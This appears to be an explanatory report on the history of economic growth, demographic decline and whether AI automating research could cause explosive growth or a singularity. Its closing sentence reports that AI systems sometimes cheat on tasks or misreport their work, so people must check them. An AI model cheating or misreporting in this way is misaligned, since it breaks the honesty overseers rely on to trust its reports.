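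The historian Joel Mokyr emphasises knowledge, and distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. People in many societies found good techniques by trial and error, but without understanding them they couldn't tell which changes were worth trying, and progress gradually stopped. In Europe during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, scholars and craftsmen increasingly shared their knowledge through letters, books and societies, so one invention could lead to the next. Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work. The economist Wim Naudé agrees that scientific knowledge mattered but criticises the prizewinners' theories for neglecting energy.

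Robert Allen, another economic historian, makes energy central to his explanation. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned fuel paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for making yarn, earned its owner a return of 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and would have lost money in India. Engineers eventually improved such machines enough to make them profitable in low-wage countries too. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have since found that English spinners, most of them women and children, earned very little. Their finding undermines the example of the jenny more than the argument about coal.

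Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China, around the mouth of the Yangtze, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. Both regions were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped because it had coal close to its workshops and could get cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, much of it grown by slaves. Pomeranz estimated that replacing American cotton with British wool in 1830 would have taken over 23 million acres, more than all of Britain's crop and pasture land. Later estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues suggest that the Yangtze region began falling behind around 1700, before American cotton could have made much difference.

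In Galor's theory, an industrial revolution is the likely result of a long build-up, while Pomeranz attributes it largely to luck. Mokyr and Allen are in between. Mokyr thinks useful knowledge accumulated in Europe because of an unusual culture and because rival states couldn't suppress new ideas everywhere at once. In Allen's account, the new machines required centuries of earlier progress in trade and metalworking, but also a country that happened to have high wages and a lot of coal.

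The choice between these explanations affects Hanson's forecast. He suggests that a new mode might need an economy of a certain minimum size, or that a larger economy might offer more chances to discover one. Either would justify counting doublings, and Galor's threshold works in a similar way. But the position of English coalfields has nothing to do with the size of the world economy. If Pomeranz is right, farming could have gone on for two more doublings or ten, and we can't use the number it reached to predict how long industry will last.

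Farming arose independently at least eleven times, so we can say that it was likely under the right conditions. We can't judge how likely industry was in the same way, because it arose once and spread so quickly that no other society had time to invent it on its own.

### The singularity that has already happened

Some writers who see the industrial revolution as a unique break use it to argue against expecting another. The statistician Cosma Shalizi did so in a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). Shalizi found all the features usually ascribed to a future technological singularity in the "long nineteenth century", and considered that singularity over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, distances shrank, and people's lives became entangled with machines. Markets and bureaucracies emerged as vast systems that process information without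 regard for people.

DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees but extends the period. He argues that before about 1800 the economy changed so slowly that a historian of any one century could treat it as background, and that since then it has been the main force in history. The years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and those from 1870 to 2010 set the pattern of modern life. For thousands of years most people farmed, wove or dug, but in the richest countries few now do. In a later introduction to the essay, DeLong added that we may never see such a profound change happen so quickly again.

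Both describe what this report calls a tipping point, not the singularity of an equation. Growth rates don't support Shalizi's end date, because the world economy grew more than twice as fast in the 1950s and 1960s as it had before 1914. But his claim is about how different life became, and he has a good case for that, because someone from 1918 would probably find today's world easier to understand than someone from 1750 would find the world of 1918.

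But that doesn't make another such change unlikely. Hanson also calls the industrial revolution a singularity and treats it as evidence that singularities happen. A farmer in 1700 could have said that the great change in human life was in the past, but the industrial revolution was still to come.

### What to expect if growth moves in steps

If growth moves in steps, today's steady growth is weak evidence against another jump. In Hanson's model a new mode can grow inside the old economy for a long time before it affects the total. He gives scientific journals as a possible example. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. But spotting the next mode early would be difficult, because many industries grow quickly and nearly all slow down before they are large enough to change the whole economy.

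A forecaster can still give a further jump some probability without knowing its cause. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* calls this an "ignorance perspective": growth has sped up greatly before, and nobody understands why well enough to rule out another acceleration. This supports spreading probability over a long period rather than predicting a date. A series of steps has no equivalent of the singularity date that one can calculate from a hyperbola's constants.

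The timing is uncertain. Hanson now expects world population to peak in about thirty years and innovation to fade as the economy shrinks. He calculates that if population then halves every sixty years, total further innovation will equal only about what 73 more years of growth at recent rates would have brought. After that, he expects a pause that could last centuries, unless cheap machines with human-level abilities arrive first.

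## The view that acceleration ended in the twentieth century

Hanson expects innovation to fade because there will eventually be fewer people to innovate. Other researchers think the decisive change came in the twentieth century, when extra output stopped producing extra people. On this view, growth stopped accelerating because this broke Kremer's idea feedback loop, and it won't accelerate again by itself.

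### When growth stopped speeding up

World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen to about 0.8%. World output grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 4.9% a year. Since 1980 it has grown by about 2.9% a year on average and nearly quadrupled. Under hyperbolic growth with B at 0.55, the growth rate of output should have doubled over that time, but it has hardly changed.

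Growth in income per person levelled off much earlier in the richest countries. In the United States it has been close to 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, two world wars and the spread of computers. These figures matter most to an argument about ideas, because a country that already uses the best technology can't grow by copying others. Poorer countries can, so the world total is harder to interpret. After 1945, western Europe and Japan had war damage to repair and American methods to adopt, so they grew unusually fast in the 1950s and 1960s. Part of the slowdown since 1973 is the end of that recovery.

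### Why more output stopped meaning more people

The demographic transition is the shift from high to low birth and death rates as societies grow richer. Deaths usually fall first, because of cleaner water, better food and vaccines. If births and deaths each equal 4% of the population a year, the population is steady. If deaths then fall to 1.5% while births stay at 4%, it grows by 2.5% a year. Some decades later births fall, and growth slows again. World population growth was fastest in the 1960s because deaths had fallen in most countries and births had not yet followed.

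Births fall for several reasons, and researchers disagree about how much each one matters. When most children survive, parents don't need to have six to be confident of raising two. Schooling makes each child more expensive, as in Galor's theory. Women with education and paid work give up more income when they stop working to raise children, and contraception makes smaller families easier to plan. The think tank IISD reports that women worldwide now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990.

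In a Malthusian economy, 10% more output eventually means 10% more people, and so 10% more potential inventors. After the demographic transition, 10% more output makes the existing people 10% richer, and they may well respond by having fewer children. A richer society can still spend more on research, but it has to draw its researchers from a population that no longer grows with its income.

The link would eventually have broken even if nobody had wanted a smaller family. If every woman had seven children and all of them survived, the population would multiply by 3.5 each generation, or grow by about 4.5% a year. Hyperbolic growth requires a growth rate that rises without limit, which human biology doesn't allow.

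### Growth that depends on adding researchers

The economist Charles Jones worked out what happens to technology when population growth no longer depends on output. His research equation, which Kremer used in his more general model, is

new technology each year = r·L^λ·A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, where Kremer had the whole population. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and φ for the effect of existing technology, A, on further invention. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

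g = r·L^λ / A^(1−φ)

Jones assumes that φ is below 1. The bottom of the fraction then rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces a smaller and smaller percentage gain. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn / (1 − φ)

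The economy tends towards this rate from above or below. If technology grows faster, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the opposite happens. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. A one-time increase in the number of researchers makes everyone permanently richer but speeds up growth only temporarily.

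Suppose λ is 1 and φ is −2, so that 1 − φ is 3. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers then stops rising, technology's growth slows gradually. The cube of A rises by the same amount each year, so a century later technology is 59% better than when the number stopped rising, and its growth rate has fallen to 0.25% a year.

With φ equal to 1, as in the simple version of Kremer's model, a fixed number of researchers would produce exponential growth forever, and a rising number would make growth accelerate. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) calls such models fully endogenous. They fit the twentieth century badly, because the number of American researchers rose enormously without a similar rise in the growth rate.

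The semi-endogenous formula also has a difficulty, because American population growth of about 1% a year or less in recent decades accounts, in the example, for only about 0.3% annual growth in technology. The proposed explanation is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population, because a rising share of people went into research and stayed longer in school. This could also explain why, as Roodman points out, American incomes grew steadily while population growth fell. But the growing share of researchers would have had to offset slower population growth quite closely for over a century, and the model does not explain why it would.

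The share of people in research can't rise forever either, but it can still rise a lot, since only about one person in a thousand worldwide works in research. Raising that share tenfold would let the number of researchers grow by 4% a year for 58 years even if the population stayed the same. Much of the increase could come from countries that are only now building up their universities and laboratories.

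### Measuring whether ideas get harder to find

The formula depends on φ being below 1. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculated "research productivity" by dividing the growth rate of some measure of progress by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. If φ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

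The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, which means the number needed doubled about every ten years. For corn and soybeans, research effort on better seeds rose more than twentyfold from the late 1960s to the late 2000s, while yields kept rising at about the same pace. The increase in research effort is smaller if research on protecting crops is also counted.

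For the whole American economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate of decline, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep productivity growth steady. With λ at 1, the figures imply that 1 − φ is about 3.

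*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a long critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, objects first to the definition of an idea. Bloom and his coauthors count an idea as something that raises a quantity by a given percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the research productivity behind Moore's law rose rather than fell. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, so by this measure each researcher became about 64,000 times as productive. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the research, likewise questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark.

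This is a fair complaint about the title. Bloom and colleagues say that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be more accurate. The complaint does little to weaken Jones's argument, which is about exponential growth. Finding out whether a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at 2% a year requires measuring ideas in percentages.

The medical figures are weaker. Life expectancy rises by a roughly steady number of years, not a steady percentage, so Bloom and his coauthors switched to counting years of life saved. Guzey and colleagues point out that if ideas are defined to fit each field's trend, the measured output of ideas stays about the same, so research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. They calculate that a third definition, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, would make medical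 researchers 1.2 times as productive in 2006 as in 1975.

The counts of researchers are uncertain too. Bloom and his coauthors report that leaving out the chip companies' other research cuts the 18-fold rise to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues show that a few further assumptions, such as allowing for research on solar cells and sensors, could cancel the rise, although they don't believe it was really zero.

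Evidence from single industries can't settle the question, because new fields may open as progress in old ones slows. A nineteenth-century economist might have found that better gears were getting harder to design and learned nothing about transistors. Bloom and his coauthors accept this, so their conclusion depends mainly on the figures for the whole economy.

Productivity is a poor guide to invention over short periods. American productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italian productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though income per person had doubled. Recessions affect the measure, and it misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia. But the fall in research productivity since the 1930s is too large for these flaws to explain. If productivity grew by even 1% a year in the 1930s, and each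 researcher were still as effective as then, productivity would now be growing by 23% a year. Errors in the statistics could change the estimate of φ a good deal, but they could hardly raise it to 1.

It's less clear that the modern estimate applies to the distant past. The estimate puts φ at about −2. In Kremer's more general model, that value makes B zero when land's share of output is one third, so growth in the farming era would have been only exponential, even with the feedback loop intact. If land's share was a quarter, B would be 0.25, which is still low. Either the difficulty of finding ideas rose more slowly in the past than it does now, or the modern estimate is too high.

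### What happens if the population shrinks

Jones's formula gives no growth in the long run if the number of researchers stops rising. In his 2022 article, he found that if the number falls, all future progress adds up to a finite amount.

If the population falls by 1% a year, the total years of life still to be lived are only 100 times today's population. Humanity therefore has the equivalent of 100 more years of research at today's level, however long it survives. (Hanson's figure of 73 more years of innovation comes from similar reasoning.) A constant population would do that much research in the next century, improving technology by 59% in the earlier example, and would then continue. With the shrinking population, the total improvement approaches 59% but never exceeds it. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards level off while the number of people falls towards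 zero.

The table gives the level at which income per person finally settles, as a multiple of today's, if it is now growing at 1% a year and λ is 1.

| Yearly fall in population | Ideas no harder to find (φ = 1) | Ideas harder to find (φ = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Even the fully endogenous model ends in stagnation, so this result doesn't depend on the disputed estimates of research productivity. Those estimates affect only how rich people are when growth stops.

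A shrinking population would have more land per person, but Jones explains that it would have more machines per person only if it shrank faster than the machines wore out. Machines and buildings lose 3% to 5% of their value a year, and he expects populations to shrink by perhaps 1% at most, so the decline alone would not provide more machines per person to make up for the lack of ideas.

Jones also examined a version in which parents choose how many children to have. They don't take into account that a child's ideas will benefit everybody, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this, and if it acts early enough, population and incomes both keep growing, an outcome that Jones calls the "Expanding Cosmos". But if the population shrinks for too long first, even the best policy from then on leads to the empty planet.

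### The latest projections

When Jones wrote, world population was usually expected to level off at eight or ten billion. It now looks more likely to fall. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. It projects a peak in the mid-2080s, followed by only a slight fall to 10.2 billion in 2100.

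The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect a much earlier peak. In *Terra Incognita*, they argue that world fertility is probably below replacement in 2026 for the first time in history. Their model puts the peak in 2056, at about 9 billion people, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News) in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). Fertility is trending downward in 219 countries and territories, and they found no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them. The fall has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, whose larger families demographers had expected to keep the world total up.

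It is hard to establish whether world fertility has already fallen below replacement. Replacement is about 2.1 births per woman where few children die, and slightly more for the world as a whole. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates of world fertility: 2.2, 2.25 and 2.29. Many countries don't register all their births, so the gap between these estimates and replacement is smaller than the likely error. Long-range population forecasts differ far more. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues cite a range of 4 to 15 billion people for 2100.

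Most recoveries from very low fertility have not lasted. By 2006, women in 55 countries and territories were having fewer than 1.5 children on average. In 40 of them, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 children per woman, but *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that 32 of the 40 have since dropped back below 1.5. Much of the recovery happened because women stopped postponing births, not because they wanted larger families.

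Over a longer period, groups that have many children could reverse the decline. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If a group makes up 1% of a population and grows by 3% a year while everyone else declines by 1%, it becomes the majority in about 115 years. Its descendants would have to stay in the group and keep having large families, which few groups have done as they grew richer.

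A shrinking population doesn't necessarily reduce output right away. China's population has shrunk for four years and Japan's for fifteen. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* explains that total output still rises if output per worker grows faster than employment falls. Jones's result is about the very long run. Because world population is still decades from its peak and so few people work in research, the number of researchers could keep rising for much of this century.

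### Cancelled in 1960, or only paused?

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander popularized the population argument, calling 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. He plotted the doubling time of world output against the number of years before 2020, with both axes logarithmic. From ancient times until about 1960, the points fell close to a straight line, a trend that implied a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. After 1960, doubling times stopped falling.

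Alexander credited most of the explanation to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. By the industrial revolution, output was growing faster than people could multiply, so incomes rose. Machines made up for some of the missing workers, but "tractors can't invent things". Societies could still send more people to college, but they could no longer turn money into researchers by feeding a larger population.

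The graph depends on an arbitrary choice of date. When one reader replaced 2020 with 2050 or 2100, the most recent points moved much closer to the line. However, a graph of doubling time against the size of the economy uses no such date. That graph and the plain growth rates both show the same turn.

The year 1960 is less well supported. Population growth kept rising until the late 1960s, output grew at record rates until 1973, and American incomes had been growing at a steady rate for decades before either date. Alexander's explanation fits a change spread over a century better than one in a single year, because birth rates fell first in the countries that did most of the research. His graph makes the industrial revolution look like part of the earlier trend, but Roodman's tests showed that nineteenth-century growth departed from that trend, so the acceleration may not have followed one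 smooth curve before it ended.

Against this view, Roodman argues that a century or two of steady growth could be a temporary departure from the hyperbola. There have been longer departures, such as the halt in population growth around the time of the Roman Empire. Growth later resumed and became faster than ever, though someone living at the end of that halt could have concluded that it was over.

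But the halt in Roman times left the feedback loop intact. People who had more food still raised more children, so growth could resume once conditions improved. Today people have more food than ever but are raising fewer children. If better conditions stopped the loop, further improvement won't restart it. The Roman case shows that long halts can end, but gives little reason to expect this one to end in the same way.

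The case for a permanent end therefore depends on nothing replacing people as the source of ideas. Jones's formula contains the growth rate of researchers, who need not be human. The Globe Post suggests that advances in computing might prevent the empty planet by making research more productive. A one-time improvement wouldn't be enough, though. A tool that doubled every researcher's output would double r, which speeds up growth for a while but doesn't appear in the formula for the long-run rate. A lasting substitute, whether AI or something else, would have to multiply as the economy grew, as people did before the demographic transition.

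## The view that AI could restart the acceleration

Higher output no longer leads to more people, but if AI systems could do research as well as people, a richer society could get more researchers by buying more computers. Their ideas would raise output, which would pay for still more computers. This would restart Kremer's idea feedback loop, with growth in the number of computers replacing population growth.

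It would also run faster. Raising and training a scientist takes more than twenty years, but a company that has trained one AI system can run as many copies as its computers will hold. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million researchers if expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate each day by the about half a million that models use on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but the leading AI companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

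A single jump of that size would speed up growth only temporarily, like any one-time increase in researchers in Jones's model. For growth to keep accelerating, the workforce must keep expanding, either because people buy more computers or because better software lets each computer do more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in software efficiency with population growth among automated researchers.

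### Solomonoff's equations

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out an early version of this loop. The computing power that a dollar buys was then doubling about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so twice as many of them would achieve a doubling every two years. He then supposed that people spend a fixed sum each year on machines that do computer science. His equations are

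yearly increase in c = R·x

growth rate of x = 0.173·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 buys machines equal to the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The growth rate of 0.173 gives a doubling every four years.

As machines get cheaper, the same spending adds more of them, and the larger community makes machines cheaper still. Once c is large, its growth rate is proportional to its size, so it follows a hyperbola with B equal to 1. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

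Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Forty years later, ten thousand such machines, enough to match the human community, would cost $100 million. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, his equations would reach infinity in about 11 years. He commented that "infinity is a bit high" and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold instead. He also warned that the equations would break down near the singularity, because they hold only if engineers keep finding radically new kinds of hardware.

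His assumption about research, which sets φ to 1 in Jones's terms, is the weak point. If it were right, the 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues found would have made chips improve 18 times faster.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) similarly assumes that once an AI has taken over its own engineering, it improves at a rate proportional to its ability. If ability had been doubling every 18 months until then, the singularity follows just over two years later. As in Lee's population model, there is no singularity if the rate depends only on the logarithm of ability.

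### The condition for a singularity in software

In Jones's research equation, technology gains r·L^λ·A^φ each year. Let A now measure the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on it. If the number of computers is fixed, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. L is then proportional to A, and replacing it gives

growth rate of A = s·A^(λ+φ−1)

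where s is a constant. This is the growth equation with B = λ + φ − 1, so there is a singularity if λ + φ is above 1.

Many researchers write the same condition as a ratio, λ/(1 − φ), which they call the returns to research. If the ratio is 1.5, research effort that grows by 10% a year leads to technology that grows by 15% a year. When the technology itself does the research, research effort then grows by 15% too, and technology grows even faster. If the ratio is below 1, growth slows with each round.

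The table shows one case in which progress accelerates and one in which it slows. In both, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace. The accelerating case uses values that Chan and colleagues averaged from three areas of AI research. The values in the slowing case are illustrative.

| | Accelerating | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| φ | −0.01 | 0 |
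| λ + φ | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Returns to research | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| First four doublings (months) | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4 |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | 9 years |

In the accelerating case, after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and the singularity comes two months later. In the slowing case, progress never stops, but after nine doublings the next one takes almost two and a half years. Nine doublings are a 500-fold improvement, so AI could change a great deal even if λ + φ is below 1. Chan and colleagues point out that returns must eventually drop below 1 in any case, because computation has physical limits.

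This condition is harder to meet than the one for Kremer's farming economy. With λ at 1, φ must be above zero instead of above −2, because a 1% improvement in software efficiency supports only 1% more researchers, not the 3% of the farming economy. The long acceleration of the past therefore doesn't guarantee that a software loop would accelerate too, even if the two work the same way.

### Which kinds of automation lead to a singularity

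Research on software is a small part of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked more generally what happens to growth when machines take over tasks in producing goods or ideas. (One of the two Joneses is Charles Jones, whose research equation they use.)

| What machines take over | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| A larger but fixed share of research tasks | More technology, but the same long-run growth rate |
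| A steady share of the remaining research tasks each year | Faster exponential growth |
| All production of goods, while technology improves steadily | The growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite |
| All research | A singularity, if φ is above zero |

The first two results assume that every research task is necessary and that more of one can't easily make up for less of another, so the tasks that people still do limit total research output. If machines take over a steady share of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of people concentrate on ever fewer tasks. When the number of people per task rises by 1% a year and φ is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year. Automation could therefore prevent the empty planet without ever being complete, provided that it outpaced the fall in population and that φ was above zero. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy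 put φ at about −2.

If machines do all the work of producing goods, output is proportional to the number of machines, because a shortage of workers no longer makes an extra machine less useful. Suppose that the stock of machines is worth three years' output, 24% of output goes into new machines, 5% of machines wear out each year and technology improves by 1% a year. New machines then add 8% to the stock each year, so output grows by 8 − 5 + 1 = 4% a year. After 70 years technology has doubled, so each machine produces twice as much and growth is 12%. Growth reaches 30% after about 145 years. So complete automation of production doesn't have to bring explosive growth soon. The timing depends on how quickly machines can make more machines and how fast technology improves.

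Automating all research has a stronger effect, because ideas raise output, higher output allows more investment in machines, and machines produce more ideas. Aghion and colleagues find a singularity if φ is above zero, the same condition as for software when λ is 1.

They also show that a singularity doesn't strictly require complete automation. If machines can make up for missing human work to some extent, the condition is that γ is above 1, where

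γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)]

Here α is the automated share of production tasks, β is the automated share of research tasks, and σ measures how strongly technology raises output. The first bracket is the percentage by which output eventually rises when technology improves by 1% and people invest in more machines. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when there are 1% more machines. If their product is above 1, each pass through the loop produces a larger gain than the last. In Aghion and colleagues' example, α, β and φ are all one half, so a singularity occurs if σ is above one half.

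The example assumes an optimistic value of φ. With φ at −2 and σ at 1, γ is only 0.5 if machines do all of the research and a third of the production. For a singularity in output, the automated share of production would have to exceed two thirds. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate, machines would have to take over most ordinary work as well as research.

Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit. Output grows to infinity only if the AI can also keep raising productivity at physical tasks.

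### Davidson's case for explosive growth

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson (2021), a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines explosive growth as 30% a year, a rate at which the world economy doubles every two to three years. In the full study, he examines whether growth will exceed that rate by 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance that someone would develop AI able to drive growth of 20% to 30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave good reasons to dismiss such high estimates.

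He concluded that it did not. He attributes the long acceleration to the idea feedback loop and its end to the demographic transition. If AI systems can do people's work in both production and research, output will again produce all of its own inputs. The theory then predicts accelerating growth by default, and anyone who expects growth to stay at 3% has to explain why. Roodman's equations partly support this, since growth in them accelerates much more readily when output can add workers.

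Much of this argument relies on estimates of ancient output, but Davidson has another that doesn't depend on them or on population figures from before 1700. He starts with the models that economists built to explain steady growth in the twentieth century. In these models, investment alone can't sustain growth, because each extra machine has fewer people to run it. Davidson changes one assumption and lets machines do the workers' jobs. Extra machines then remain useful, and the output they add can be invested in more machines. He reports that most such models predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers well enough.

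The argument depends on the assumption that machines can replace nearly all human work, which can't be tested against twentieth-century growth. Davidson also considered a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. He gives the survey limited weight because it showed the experts growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI. AI researchers are more open to the idea of explosive growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a survey in which their median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

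Davidson concluded in his study, published by Coefficient Giving, that explosive growth is "plausible but far from certain". He also thought stagnation was plausible, since the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly if AI doesn't replace them.

The research group Epoch AI later built *GATE* (2025), which simulates such scenarios year by year. It combines a model of how computing power and better algorithms advance AI, a model of how AI automates tasks, and a version of Jones's growth model in which people choose how much to invest. It also includes the costs of expanding quickly, which simpler models ignore. Users can change the assumptions and see how investment, automation and growth respond, so it is better suited to comparing scenarios than to estimating which is likely.

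### Three loops at different speeds

The software loop is the fastest. An AI company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, although training a new one from scratch can take three months or more. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. Each round takes years, because companies have to build or refit factories before they can make the new chips. The slowest loop runs through the physical economy, where robots would build mines, power stations, factories and more robots. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly speed up growth even without automated research.

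The software loop is the fastest but the least certain to keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, which is one part of the physical loop. These are the judgements of a few researchers, but the order makes sense because chip production can grow by copying existing factories, while software improves only through new ideas.

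The loops can also support one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. In the economic loops, higher output pays for more computing power and data. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and two economic loops had strengths of 0.2 each, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate, even though no single loop would be strong enough to cause this alone.

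Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out the general theory behind this result. Their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, produced a singularity within six years when AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. That timeline depends on software research being completely automated, which hasn't happened yet.

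A software singularity also wouldn't necessarily accelerate growth in world output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that most work requires. The software loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become extraordinarily good at improving its own code, and at other tasks whose answers are easy to check, while the rest of the economy grew much as before.

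### Estimates of returns to research in software

The software loop accelerates only if returns to research are above 1, so researchers have tried to measure them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2024 study of software by Ege Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed at the time. Returns might be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but the evidence was inconclusive.

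Chan and colleagues report later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method. If growth is steady, returns to research equal the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, as do research staff and computing power for experiments. That puts returns at 1, exactly at the threshold. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 2.5-fold a year for one stage of training large models to tenfold for the whole process. With the same growth in research effort, these give returns of 0.8 and 2.1, so the data can't yet show whether returns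 in software are above or below 1.

The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the period they cover, and some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from larger experiments. The average λ of 1.40 may be a sign of this. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when one would expect less than a doubling because some work is duplicated. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the estimated returns.

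In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine how the condition changes if research needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. In an intermediate case, where each can partly replace the other, a singularity requires (1 − γ)λ + φ to be above 1. Here γ is the weight of experimental computing in research, not the γ of Aghion and colleagues. With λ at 1.40 and φ at −0.01, γ must be below about 28%. If researchers can replace computing power less easily than in this case, φ alone must be above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once weaken the usual evidence for an explosion, but still considers one probable once AI automates research.

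New ideas may also be easier for AI to find than for people. Human scientists have to learn ever more before they can contribute anything new, and an AI that can absorb most of what is known might avoid this problem. But as Aghion and colleagues put it, better fishermen don't change "what is in the pond". If the remaining ideas are inherently harder to find, they will be harder for AI to find too.

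### How much research AI does now

The condition λ + φ > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work, so people have to check what they do.

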